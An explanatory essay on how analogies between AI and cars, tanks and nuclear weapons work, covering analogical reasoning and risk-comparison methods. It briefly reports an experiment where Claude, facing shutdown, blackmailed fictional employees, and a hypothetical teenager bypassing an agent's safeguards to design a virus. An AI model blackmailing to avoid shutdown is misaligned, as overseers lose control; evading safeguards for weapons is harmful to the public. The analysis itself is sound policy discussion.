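# Comparing AI to Cars, Tanks and Nuclear Weapons: How the Analogies Work and Where They Mislead

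## Three comparisons and what each is used to prove

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to cars (including self-driving cars), tanks or nuclear weapons. They use the comparison to draw conclusions about how large the danger is, who may control the technology or what rules it needs. The familiar machine is the source of the analogy, and AI, or one particular AI system, is the target. The governance researcher Matthijs Maas has collected 55 analogies for AI, but these three span a very wide range of harm, and one essay of March 2026 uses them all.

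The economics writer Noah Smith wrote the essay *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* on the blog Noahpinion in response to a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War. He begins with the law on owning weapons. As he describes it, a private American may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun, and certainly not a nuclear bomb. He argues that the state needs a monopoly on the use of force because a government that a private militia can defeat can no longer make laws or keep the public safe. Although the owner of a single nuclear bomb could not defeat the whole US military, the military could not stop that owner from destroying a city.

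Cars are the exception in this scheme. A driver can kill a crowd of people with a car, yet the public may own cars because regulating them like guns would devastate the economy. Smith grants that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely by themselves, resemble cars in that keeping them from the public would sacrifice large productivity gains. But he doubts that this explains the lack of rules for agents. He suspects that governments have left them alone because nobody has yet used one for mass violence, much as the world did not see airliners as weapons before 11 September 2001.

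Smith's main example is an angry teenager who bypasses a coding agent's safeguards, tells it to design a lethal virus and has it find a laboratory that will make and mail a sample. He concludes that agents are, or soon will be, more powerful than any gun and far more powerful than a tank, and that the public gets them without licences, monitoring or central control. An update to the essay adds a precedent suggested by a reader. Hobbyists used to fly radio-controlled aircraft at the edge of town, and drones descended from those aircraft now destroy oil refineries.

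Other writers tend to use only one of the comparisons. Those who choose the car usually want to show that a society can accept some harm from a useful machine and reduce that harm with safety rules while people keep using the machine. Stout (2026) argues similarly in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* that AI is risky, but so are electricity, aviation, pharmaceuticals and teenagers with driving licences, and that the harder question is where the risk attaches and whether a proposed rule aims at that point. Writers who compare AI to a tank, a kind of force that the state reserves to itself, mostly want to show that no private person or company should possess something that could stand up to an army. Those who compare AI to nuclear weapons argue that if it could do catastrophic harm on that scale, ordinary product rules are not enough, and it needs exceptional controls like those that states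 have placed on bombs and the material for making them.

### Models, agents and weights

Smith compares "frontier AI" to nuclear bombs and "AI agents" to guns, tanks and cars. Frontier AI and AI agents are different things.

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Developers train it on very large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand, and training adjusts millions or billions of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with input from more than 100 experts, describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, the layered structure inside the model. A trained model's weights can be stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy, which matters for arguments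 about control. A company can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access to the model, or publish them for download, which makes the model open-weight.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, so the label passes to newer models as the technology improves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no threshold for size or computing power. Its definition is broader than most because it also includes leading models for specialised fields and the agents and robots that developers build on frontier models.

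In the same report, an AI agent is a system that needs fairly little human help to plan a task with several steps and carry it out, using tools and acting on its surroundings as it goes. It might run code, search the web or fill in forms on a website. Smith's argument depends on an agent being able to do bad things itself, whereas a chatbot could only teach or persuade a person to do them.

Smith presents this as a step beyond *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei worries about an AI that walks an untrained person through making a biological weapon, while Smith describes an agent that does the work itself. The gap is smaller than Smith suggests, because the "powerful AI" that Amodei defines near the start of his essay can order materials, direct experiments and work alone for weeks.

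The usual measure of how much agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. As Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it would take a human expert, and a model's time horizon is the length of task at which the model succeeds about half the time. When Smith wrote, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours on software tasks. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

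METR's researchers have since added much longer tasks, and published new results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The March and November figures come from different sets of tasks, so the ratio between them is only a rough guide to progress over those eight months.

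Agents do worse when a task calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly because developers train models by rewarding correct results, which works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but less well where success is vague or slow to confirm. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. In late 2026, an agent can often do a week of software work if a computer can check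 the result, but it is a poor substitute for a good colleague when people have to judge the quality of the work.

AI as a whole is also described as a general-purpose technology and as dual-use. Economists call a technology general-purpose when most of the economy uses it and many products contain it, as with electricity or the combustion engine, which drives both cars and tanks. The phrase "general-purpose AI", which Bengio and colleagues use throughout, has a narrower meaning. It refers to AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses or, more loosely, both beneficial and harmful ones. Research on viruses is a standard example, since the same knowledge can help make a vaccine or a weapon.

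### Three questions inside each comparison

Anyone who compares AI to a car, a tank or a nuclear weapon takes a position on how much harm is possible, how that harm would come about, and who should decide what happens with the technology. Often they argue for only one of these positions.

The harms attributed to AI vary enormously in scale. Qiao and colleagues find that crime, false information and failures in critical systems have already done real damage, that effects on jobs and education are building up gradually, and that the conditions that could set off a catastrophe remain poorly understood. Smith describes the extreme end, writing that one engineered virus could kill millions of people and a hundred released together could bring down civilisation. The choice of source usually determines which scale of harm is discussed, but it indicates little about how likely that harm is. Bengio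 and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and a comparison with a nuclear bomb conveys mainly the severity.

Above all, the comparisons obscure how the harm would come about. In an accident, the system fails at its job, as when a self-driving car does not detect a pedestrian or a model gives a doctor a wrong dose. In misuse, the system works and a person directs it at a victim. The system may also take a harmful course of action that neither its developer nor its user intended. Researchers call an AI's propensity to act against human intentions or values misalignment. Bengio and colleagues group accidents and loss of control under "malfunctions" and treat malicious use as a separate category. They also have a category for systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market, which come from the spread of AI through society rather than from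 a single culprit or failure.

Amodei draws the lines differently. He imagines a country of 50 million people appearing around 2027, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and asks what a national security adviser should fear from it. The country might have hostile aims of its own, which he calls autonomy risk. It might follow instructions like a band of mercenaries, and terrorists might hire some of its people. Or a dictator or a company might control the whole country and use it to seize power. (He adds economic disruption and the indirect effects of rapid change.)

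Amodei describes the danger from terrorists as a combination of motive and ability. Few people now have the skill to release a plague, and those who do tend to have careers and a lot to lose. AI could give that skill to a disturbed loner. His evidence for the danger from autonomy includes a laboratory experiment in which Anthropic's researchers told the company's model, Claude, that it was going to be shut down. Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and models from other developers often did the same. Amodei cites such behaviour against people who compare AI to a robot vacuum cleaner or a model aeroplane, which nobody expects to turn on its owner.

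The same comparison can illustrate different routes to harm. Road-safety arguments mention cars because of accidents, whereas Smith mentions them because a driver can aim one at a crowd. His essay also covers more than one route. The teenager with the virus is a case of misuse, but when Smith guesses at what really worried Anthropic in its quarrel with the government, he names Skynet, the military AI in the *Terminator* films that decides on its own to turn on humanity. These dangers need different remedies. A licensing scheme might keep an agent away from the teenager, but it would not stop an agent from misbehaving in the hands of a licensed and well-meaning user.

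That leaves the question of who should decide. A car's owner often also keeps and drives it, and the state sets the rules. With AI, different parties usually hold these roles. A company holds the weights and builds in the safeguards, a customer rents access and gives the instructions, and a government may regulate either of them or want the system for itself. Smith's nuclear comparison is about the company. He argues that a firm's demand for full control over frontier AI is equivalent to saying that a private company should be allowed to possess nuclear bombs. His remarks about guns, tanks and cars are about the customers, and an answer for one group does not settle the matter for the other. A government could take charge of the weights and still let everybody rent an agent, or leave the company alone and license its users. Open-weight models complicate both plans, because everyone who downloads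 the weights has the model itself, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

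## What an argument by analogy needs in order to succeed

Noah Smith could be right that frontier AI is as destructive as a nuclear bomb and still be wrong that no private company should control it. The likeness is one claim and the rule about control is another, and the argument works only if something connects them. Philosophers usually write such arguments in a form like the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013):

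1. The source has features A and Q.
2. The target has feature A.
3. So the target probably has feature Q as well.

In Smith's comparison, the source is the bomb and the target is frontier AI. A is the power to destroy a city, and Q is being something no company should possess. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because the argument's form doesn't guarantee that whatever has A also has Q.

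Some people offer an analogy to show that a conclusion is likely, and others only to show that it deserves investigation. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the electrical fluid, so Franklin suggested that it might attract lightning too, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." A writer who compares AI to nuclear weapons to get a danger investigated needs about as much evidence as Franklin had, but one who uses the comparison to argue for a ban on private ownership of AI needs much more.

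### Why counting similarities fails

The obvious way to judge an analogy is to count the similarities between the two things. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion unless we know it is irrelevant, and logic textbooks still teach that more similarities strengthen an analogy and more differences weaken it.

Similarities are easy to find, so a similarity alone is not enough to make an argument by analogy succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, in which "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among line segments. Each swan has the same colour as itself, if one swan matches another then the second matches the first, and two swans that match a third match each other. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would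 infer from this that line segments of the same length do too.

Cars and AI agents also have plenty in common. Companies make them and sell them to the public, people use them for work, new versions come out every year, and both contain software. The same is true of office printers, and none of these similarities affects whether the user should need a licence. Differences can be irrelevant too. An agent has no wheels and burns no petrol, but this matters for almost none of the questions a legislator might have.

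Even long lists of plausible similarities have misled people. Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, points out that whales resemble fish in many ways but do not breathe through gills or lay eggs. Physicists once concluded that heat was a substance whose total amount never changes, because it flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid flows. But heat is not such a substance, because it can turn into work.

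An analogy between things that look quite different can be very strong, however, if somebody knows a law that covers both. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* describes the work of William Froude, a nineteenth-century engineer who used small model ships to predict the drag on full-sized ones. The important quantity is now called the Froude number:

F = v / √(gl)

Here v is the ship's speed, l the length of its hull and g the acceleration due to gravity. A model one twenty-fifth as long as the ship has the same Froude number when it moves at a fifth of the ship's speed. When the Froude numbers are equal, the drag from waves and eddies grows with the cube of the length, so the engineer multiplies the model's wave and eddy drag by 25³, or 15,625, to get the ship's. The model has no engine, cargo or crew, but this doesn't affect the calculation.

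In such cases, as *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* explains, the inference from source to target rests on a well-supported generalisation. In weaker analogies, the likeness only suggests a generalisation that might turn out to be true. Nobody has found an equivalent of the Froude number for dangerous technologies, so the comparisons of AI with cars, tanks and bombs are all of the weaker kind. This is normal, since people typically use analogies in fields they do not yet understand well enough for more definitive arguments, as Easwaran observes in a review of the philosopher Paul Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*.

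### What has to connect the features

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave an influential account of the missing connection in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). She set out the source and the target in two columns. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces the simplest example, a table for someone wondering whether there are humans on the moon. The last column gives Hesse's name for each row.

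| Earth | Moon | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| spherical | spherical | positive (a known similarity) |
| has an atmosphere | has no atmosphere | negative (a known difference) |
| has humans | ? | neutral (not yet known) |

Hesse calls the similarities and differences between the columns horizontal relations. She calls the relations within a column vertical, and these are usually causal. Humans on Earth depend on the atmosphere, but the planet's round shape does little to explain why they are there. The missing atmosphere would therefore defeat the argument even if the table listed fifty more similarities like roundness.

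Hesse sets three requirements for an acceptable argument by analogy. The source and target must share some observable features. Those features must be causally linked to the feature that the argument carries over from source to target. And the target must not be known to lack anything essential to the source. The theory of heat as a fluid failed the third requirement, because heat is not conserved as a fluid would be.

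These requirements are a little too strict. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Franklin knew of no causal link between his twelve properties and the attraction to metal points, but his suggestion was still reasonable. Whether a feature is essential also depends on the argument. The ease of copying an AI model's weights is central to an argument about keeping the technology out of the wrong hands, but irrelevant to one about how many people a single attack could kill.

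The neutral rows matter a great deal for AI because there are so many of them. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants, since they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons. Mill objected that we know almost nothing about the planets' other properties that might affect whether they are inhabited. The logician Susan Stebbing judged the argument less harshly because Reid had claimed so little. Both replies apply to AI, because an analogy with this many unknowns can support a claim that something could happen but gives very little support to a claim that it will.

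Hesse asked when an analogy justifies a conclusion, while the psychologist Dedre Gentner asked how people understand analogies. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) distinguishes attributes, which belong to one thing (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). To interpret an analogy, people match up the objects, discard most of their attributes and carry over the relations. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else, and it doesn't matter that they differ in size, shape and colour.

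Only some relations carry over in an analogy. When a teacher compares an atom to the solar system, pupils are meant to infer that the nucleus is heavier than the electron, as the sun is heavier than a planet, but not that the nucleus is hotter. Mass belongs to a connected system in which mass, force and motion constrain one another, and temperature is not part of it. Gentner calls the preference for connected relations systematicity. In one set of studies, people wrote mostly about relations when interpreting comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb", and they rated an analogy as more apt when they had found more relations in it.

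A writer can compare a computer program to a nuclear weapon without sounding absurd, even though the two have hardly any attributes in common, because the writer usually has in mind a set of connected relations. One example is that two rival states each build the technology because they fear the other will, and that this fear makes both less careful.

An apt analogy can still be a bad argument, and Gentner treats whether to accept its conclusions as a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a shared feature counts against the conclusion. The argument is that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Present-day Mars is also freezing, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life less likely, so the ancient planet was probably the better place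 for it.

Bartha starts from the vertical relations. A good analogical argument, according to Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, must state a clear relationship that is capable of generalisation. In practice this gives a test with two steps:

- **Prior association.** State the link, in the source, between the shared features and the feature that the argument carries over. The link may be a cause, a proof, a statistical correlation or a legal reason.
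- **Potential for generalisation.** Check whether the same link could hold in the target. If the target lacks something on which the link depends, the argument fails. Other differences do not matter.

Courts reason in this way, which is useful here because most comparisons between AI and older machines end in a proposal for a rule. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who had fallen ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it. The court's reasons were that careless manufacture could foreseeably hurt the consumer, and that the consumer had no chance to examine the product first. A later court applied the principle to engineers whose negligent repair had caused a lift to collapse. Another court refused to apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its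 defects. A lift and a crane are about equally unlike a bottle of ginger beer. The cases came out differently because one of the original reasons for liability was absent from the crane case.

Norton doubts that any such test can separate good analogies from bad ones. Each new version of the theory adds conditions to handle the last set of awkward cases, and Norton thinks there will always be another that does not fit. In Norton's view, a fact about the particular subject justifies an analogy. Galileo could infer that the moon has mountains because straight rays of sunlight cast shadows there as they do on Earth. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* concedes that such local facts "do the heavy lifting" but defends templates as a way of seeing which facts an argument needs. That defense seems right, and templates used this way are enough for judging arguments about AI. A reader can use Bartha's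 test to identify what to find out about agents or weights, but the answer has to come from evidence about them.

### Four things that look like arguments by analogy

People also compare AI to cars and bombs just to illustrate a point, which requires much less than Bartha's test. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell compared gas molecules to a swarm of bees to help readers picture how they move. The comparison might be clear or confusing, but Maxwell inferred nothing about gases from it. Dario Amodei's "country" of 50 million geniuses begins as an illustration of how much AI might be able to do. It becomes an argument if someone adds that AI can be deterred because countries can. Readers easily miss that step, and Matthew Barnett has criticised writers on AI risk for relying on analogies in this way.

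Smith's statement that agents are, or soon will be, far more powerful than a tank is a comparison of magnitude, which puts two things on one scale. To support it, Smith needs a unit, such as the number of people one user could kill, and evidence about both machines in that unit. Smith does not need to show that agents work like tanks. Concluding that agents should therefore be controlled like tanks is a further step, an argument by analogy that needs its own reasons.

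A single counterexample disproves a general rule. Suppose somebody says that a machine is safe to leave unregulated as long as nobody has used it for mass violence. Smith refutes this by pointing out that nobody had used airliners that way before 11 September 2001. The refutation works even if an AI agent is nothing like an airliner, because the rule is about machines in general. But because the example doesn't depend on any similarity between the two, it proves little about AI. It shows that a lack of past attacks is a bad reason for calm, but not how likely an attack is.

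The fourth is an estimate from a reference class, a group of past cases whose frequencies serve as a guide to a new one. Insurers do this when they set a premium from the accident records of similar drivers. Its advantage over a single analogy is that it counts the cases that turned out well along with the disasters. Its weakness is the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn discussed in the nineteenth century. Any new case belongs to many classes, and the estimate can vary greatly depending on which one is used.

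Imagine an insurer who wants to know how likely a new AI agent is to cause a serious loss in its first year. The agent acts without asking a person to approve each step, and it can spend its user's money. The insurer has these (invented) records:

| Class of past products | Products | Serious losses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| all new software | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| software that acts without approval of each step | 40 | 4 | 10% |
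| software that does so and can also spend money | 5 | 2 | 40% |

Each class is part of the one above it, and the new agent belongs to all of them. The arithmetic is correct in every row, yet the highest estimate is forty times the lowest. The products in the class of five resemble the agent most, but five cases are so few that a standard 95% confidence interval for two losses runs from about 5% to about 85%. The class of 1,000 gives a much steadier estimate, but most of its products could never have caused this sort of loss. If the insurer keeps adding details to get a closer match, the class will eventually contain no past cases.

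To choose sensibly, the insurer must know something about what causes the losses, for example that access to money matters and the colour of the logo does not. Bartha asks for the same knowledge. Someone who compares AI only to nuclear weapons, or only to cars, is in a worse position than the insurer, because their class has just one member and they picked it themselves.

### A worked example: licences for users of AI agents

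Drivers need a licence because cars can kill. It sounds reasonable to argue that users of AI agents should need one too, since agents may also be able to kill.

Bartha's first step is to state the link in the source, which here is the claim that drivers are licensed because cars can kill. That claim is wrong as given, since kitchen knives, ladders and swimming pools can also kill and people use them without a licence. A car's ability to kill is part of the reason for licensing drivers, but licensing works because of three other facts about driving.

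Driving safely depends on a skill that an examiner can test in a short drive, and that skill will still be useful decades later in almost any ordinary car. The driver is also easy to identify, because one person sits at the wheel, the car has a number plate, and the police can stop it and ask to see the licence. Much of the harm comes from drivers' mistakes and recklessness, such as speeding, looking at a phone or drink-driving, so training and the threat of losing the licence act on the cause. Licensing does much less to prevent harm from faulty brakes, which safety standards and recalls address, or from a driver who means to hit a crowd and may well have passed the test.

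The second step is to check whether each of these facts has a counterpart for AI agents.

**A testable skill.** This reason holds in part. A careful user gives an agent access only to what the task requires, makes it ask before doing anything irreversible, and checks the result. An examiner could test all of that, but the test would go out of date. At the rate Faisal reports, the length of task that agents can finish grows roughly tenfold in a year, so someone who learned to supervise an hour of an agent's work would soon be responsible for more than a working day of it. Checking longer work is also a different skill, and may require expertise in the subject that no general licence could cover.

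**An identifiable operator.** A company that rents out access to an AI agent could ask each account holder for proof of identity and a licence number. These agents could then have an identifiable operator, as cars do. But one customer can start many agents at once, and a business can build an agent into its own service so that its users hardly know it is there. In that case, it is not obvious whether the business or the user is the operator. With a downloaded open-weight model, there may be no account to check.

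**Harm mostly from operator error.** The analogy is weakest here. Some harm from agents resembles a driving mistake, as when a user carelessly gives an agent permission to delete files and it deletes the wrong ones. But Smith's teenager with the virus intends the harm, and a course in using agents competently would only help the teenager cause it. In the Anthropic experiment that Amodei describes, no user asked for the blackmail. Agents are too new to have records comparable to the decades of data on car crashes, so nobody can say with confidence that user error accounts for most of the danger.

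Matching up the objects, as Gentner does, reveals another problem. The argument assumes that the user of an agent corresponds to the driver of a car. But a driver steers from moment to moment, while the user of an agent sets a goal and may then do something else. In that respect the user is more like a taxi passenger, who names a destination and needs no licence, and the agent is the driver. If so, the same rules of the road support a different policy, which is to test the agent or the company that built it.

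So the argument fails as it stands, though a narrower one survives. If a company rents out agents for a particular job, such as moving a client's money, and the main danger is that the person in charge grants too much access or does not check the work, a licence for that person could do some of what a driving licence does. The failure also does not show that wider licensing is a bad idea. Someone worried about the teenager might want background checks like those many countries require of gun owners. But the source of that analogy is the gun, and the reason for the checks is to keep dangerous people away from the weapon, so the argument has to be tested separately.

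### A checklist for any comparison

1. What is the conclusion? It may be about how much harm is possible, how the harm would come about or who should decide.
2. What exactly is the target: a model, its weights, an agent, or AI in general? Who corresponds to the driver, the owner or the army?
3. Is the comparison meant to prove something, or is it an illustration, a comparison of magnitude, a counterexample or an estimate from past cases?
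4. Why is the conclusion true of the car, the tank or the bomb? Put the reason as a general rule and look for cases that break it.
5. Does each reason hold for AI? Mark it "yes", "no" or "unknown", and name the evidence.
6. Does any difference between the two remove one of the reasons? Ignore the differences that do not.
7. Would another source, or another way of matching up the parts, support a different conclusion?
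8. Are the surviving reasons strong enough for the conclusion, or only for a weaker one, such as "this deserves investigation"?

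## What methods of comparing risks say about cars, tanks and nuclear weapons

A writer who says that AI agents are more dangerous than tanks needs a scale that applies to both. Risk analysts have several scales, mostly developed for power stations and chemical plants, and they rank cars, tanks and nuclear weapons differently. Cars probably rank first by average deaths a year and nuclear weapons by the number of people a single event could kill, but neither measure suits tanks well.

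Most of the methods distinguish a hazard from a risk. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the ocean as an example of a hazard. Crossing it is very risky in a rowboat but not in a liner, because the liner is a safeguard. The world's nuclear arsenals are a hazard in the same sense. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine countries had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles. To estimate the risk, an analyst also needs to know how likely anyone is to fire one.

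### Expected loss

The simplest scale is expected loss, the average harm per year. An analyst lists the things that could go wrong, multiplies the yearly probability p of each by the damage d it would do, and adds up the results:

E = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ + …

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains that engineers often measure damage in money, which makes the unit of risk euros per year. Deaths per year is more useful for cars, tanks and nuclear weapons.

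The risk from cars is easy to estimate. Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). An older estimate of 1.19 million is still cited. Fatal crashes are so numerous, and the total changes so slowly, that last year's count is a good estimate of next year's expected loss.

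Even here, the choice of denominator matters. Road deaths fell by 9% between 2011 and 2025, as the road-safety charity iRAP reports in *WHO new data*, but deaths per person fell by 21%. Deaths per vehicle must have fallen much further, since the world added more than a billion vehicles. Low- and middle-income countries have 92% of the deaths but only about 60% of the vehicles, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026), so they have between seven and eight times as many deaths per vehicle as rich countries. Much of the gap presumably comes from differences in roads, laws, helmets and hospitals, so the risk of cars depends partly on a country's safeguards.

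Nuclear war has no yearly count, so estimates of its probability rely on people's judgment. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert put the chance at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%. Spread evenly over about twenty years, these come to 0.26% and 0.05% a year. Multiplying by 10 million gives 26,000 or 5,000 expected deaths a year, far fewer than die on the roads.

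But 10 million deaths was the minimum for a war to count. Williams and colleagues also list 2022 tournament forecasts of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people, by 2100. The median expert's forecast came to 0.11% a year and the median superforecaster's to 0.05%, so the expected loss is at least 880,000 or 400,000 deaths a year, respectively. With these forecasts, the expected toll of nuclear weapons is comparable to that of cars instead of negligible, mostly because they are about a bigger war.

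The two sets of forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Both groups of superforecasters gave a probability of about 0.05% a year, although one was forecasting a war that kills at least 10 million people and the other a war that kills 800 million. The groups were different and answered in different years, and only twelve experts on nuclear risk took part in 2022. These estimates are useful, but they are less reliable than the WHO's figures for roads.

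Rather than counting deaths, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* compared 17 threats to health between 2025 and 2100 in disability-adjusted life years, each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Nuclear war and the malicious use of AI ranked highest, according to *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026). A common unit lets researchers put nuclear war and tobacco in one list, but it doesn't make the probability of nuclear war any less uncertain.

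### Two dangers with the same average

Comparing risks by expected loss also means treating a rare, large harm as equivalent to a frequent, small one whenever their averages match. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) point out in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that this equivalence is an assumption, and that most people judge risk more broadly.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a war that kills 116 million people, nearly one and a half times as many as died in the Second World War. The expected loss is 0.01 × 116 million, or 1.16 million deaths a year, the same as for roads.

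| | Roads | Hypothetical war |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths a year | 1.16 million | 1.16 million |
| Deaths in a typical year | about 1.16 million | 0 |
| Deaths in a very bad year | slightly over 1.16 million | 116 million |
| Chance of a decade with no deaths | none | about 90% |

The last figure is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, which is 0.904. The chance of a whole century without the war is still 0.37 (0.99¹⁰⁰). So an official who compared the death tolls of the past ten years would nearly always conclude that roads were a serious danger and the war was none. If the official made the comparison just after the war, they would make the opposite mistake and overestimate the risk of war relative to roads.

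It is also much harder to tell whether a measure to prevent the war works than whether a road safety measure does. A law that cuts road deaths by a tenth and a treaty that cuts the yearly chance of war from 1% to 0.9% would each save 116,000 lives a year on average. The law's effect would be obvious within a few years, but historians would need tens of thousands of years of records to see the treaty's effect in the frequency of wars.

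The war would also cause later deaths, because it would kill about one person in seventy at once and destroy many of the hospitals, farms and governments that the survivors needed. An expected-loss calculation should include these deaths in d, but then the two averages are no longer equal, and the later deaths are much harder to estimate than the first 116 million.

### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

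Kaplan and Garrick dislike the saying that risk is probability times consequence, and prefer "probability and consequence". Their definition keeps the two apart. An analyst asks what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be, and writes each answer as a triplet of scenario s, probability p and damage x. The risk is the whole list:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

For cars, the list might include a driver misjudging a bend, a brake failure and a driver aiming at a crowd. Police and hospital records provide decent numbers for all three. The analyst still has to decide what belongs on the list. A list of only crashes omits exhaust fumes and carbon dioxide, which harm people who may never go near a road.

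A list of risk scenarios for tanks might include a crew overturning one during an exercise, an army invading a neighbour and a government firing on its own citizens. An analyst can use past wars to describe the consequences, but only the first scenario has a roughly stable frequency.

With nuclear weapons, the scenarios usually have several stages. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, divides the path into peace, crisis, conflict and nuclear use. This lets an analyst break one very obscure probability into three slightly less obscure ones:

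P(use) = P(crisis) × P(conflict, given a crisis) × P(use, given a conflict)

It also shows where a remedy would act. Diplomacy mainly reduces the first factor, and military deterrence matters most for the third.

Any such list is incomplete. Critics of the US government's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* said they worried about accidents its analysts hadn't thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept the point and add a row called "other" to the list. They estimate its probability like any other, starting from the fact that nothing in that row has happened yet. That probability must be small for car crashes after more than a century of driving, but for AI agents it could easily be the largest in the table. Kaplan and Garrick also observe that every alternative has its own "other" row, so the existence of unknown dangers is not by itself an argument against building something.

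An analyst can also draw the list as a graph, called a frequency–consequence curve. For each level of damage, the analyst adds up the frequencies of all the scenarios at least that bad. The *Reactor Safety Study* plotted air crashes and dam failures on one such graph, with the number of deaths along the bottom and the yearly frequency up the side.

In the hypothetical example, simplified so that every fatal crash kills exactly one person, the curve for roads starts at 1.16 million events a year and drops to zero just past one death. The curve for the war starts at 0.01 events a year and stays there up to 116 million deaths. The area under each curve is the expected loss, which is the same for both, although the curves have very different shapes. Kaplan and Garrick argue that when two curves cross, as these do, neither risk is simply bigger than the other, and ranking them requires deciding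 how much more a large disaster matters.

The height of a real risk curve is uncertain, so Kaplan and Garrick draw a family of curves, each with a level of confidence. These curves would form a narrow band for roads and a very wide one for nuclear war. It isn't clear that anyone could draw them for tanks.

None of these curves can show whether a risk is acceptable. "Considered in isolation, no risk is acceptable!" Kaplan and Garrick write, because a sensible person takes a risk only for the benefits that come with it. People accept the risk of cars, for example, because cars take them to work. By the same reasoning, even a small risk is unacceptable if a cheap measure would remove it. Anyone who argues from road deaths to AI therefore has to compare the benefits of cars and AI, the alternatives to them, and the cost of making each safer.

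### What 81 years without nuclear war can prove

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 9 August 1945. To see how much comfort this offers, suppose that the chance of nuclear war is the same number p every year, and that the years are independent, like rolls of a die. The chance of getting through n years without a war is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the record does not rule out, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

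(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For the 81 years since 1945, it gives an upper bound on p of 3/81, or about 3.7% a year.

If the true rate were above 3.7% a year, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war would have been less than one in twenty. That is a weak limit, because even at 3.7% a year a nuclear war is more likely than not within two decades. The physicist David Gross has suggested 2% a year, which he calls a crude figure, according to Particle.news' *Nobel Physicist David Gross Puts Nuclear-War Risk at 2% a Year*. At that rate, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war would still be about one in five, so the record is consistent with his figure and also with a rate close to zero.

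Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* shows how much the difference between these rates matters over the rest of the century. At 0.04% a year, the chance of nuclear use by 2100 is about one in 33. At 1%, nuclear use is more likely than not, and at 5% it is almost certain. The 81 years without nuclear use rule out only the 5% rate.

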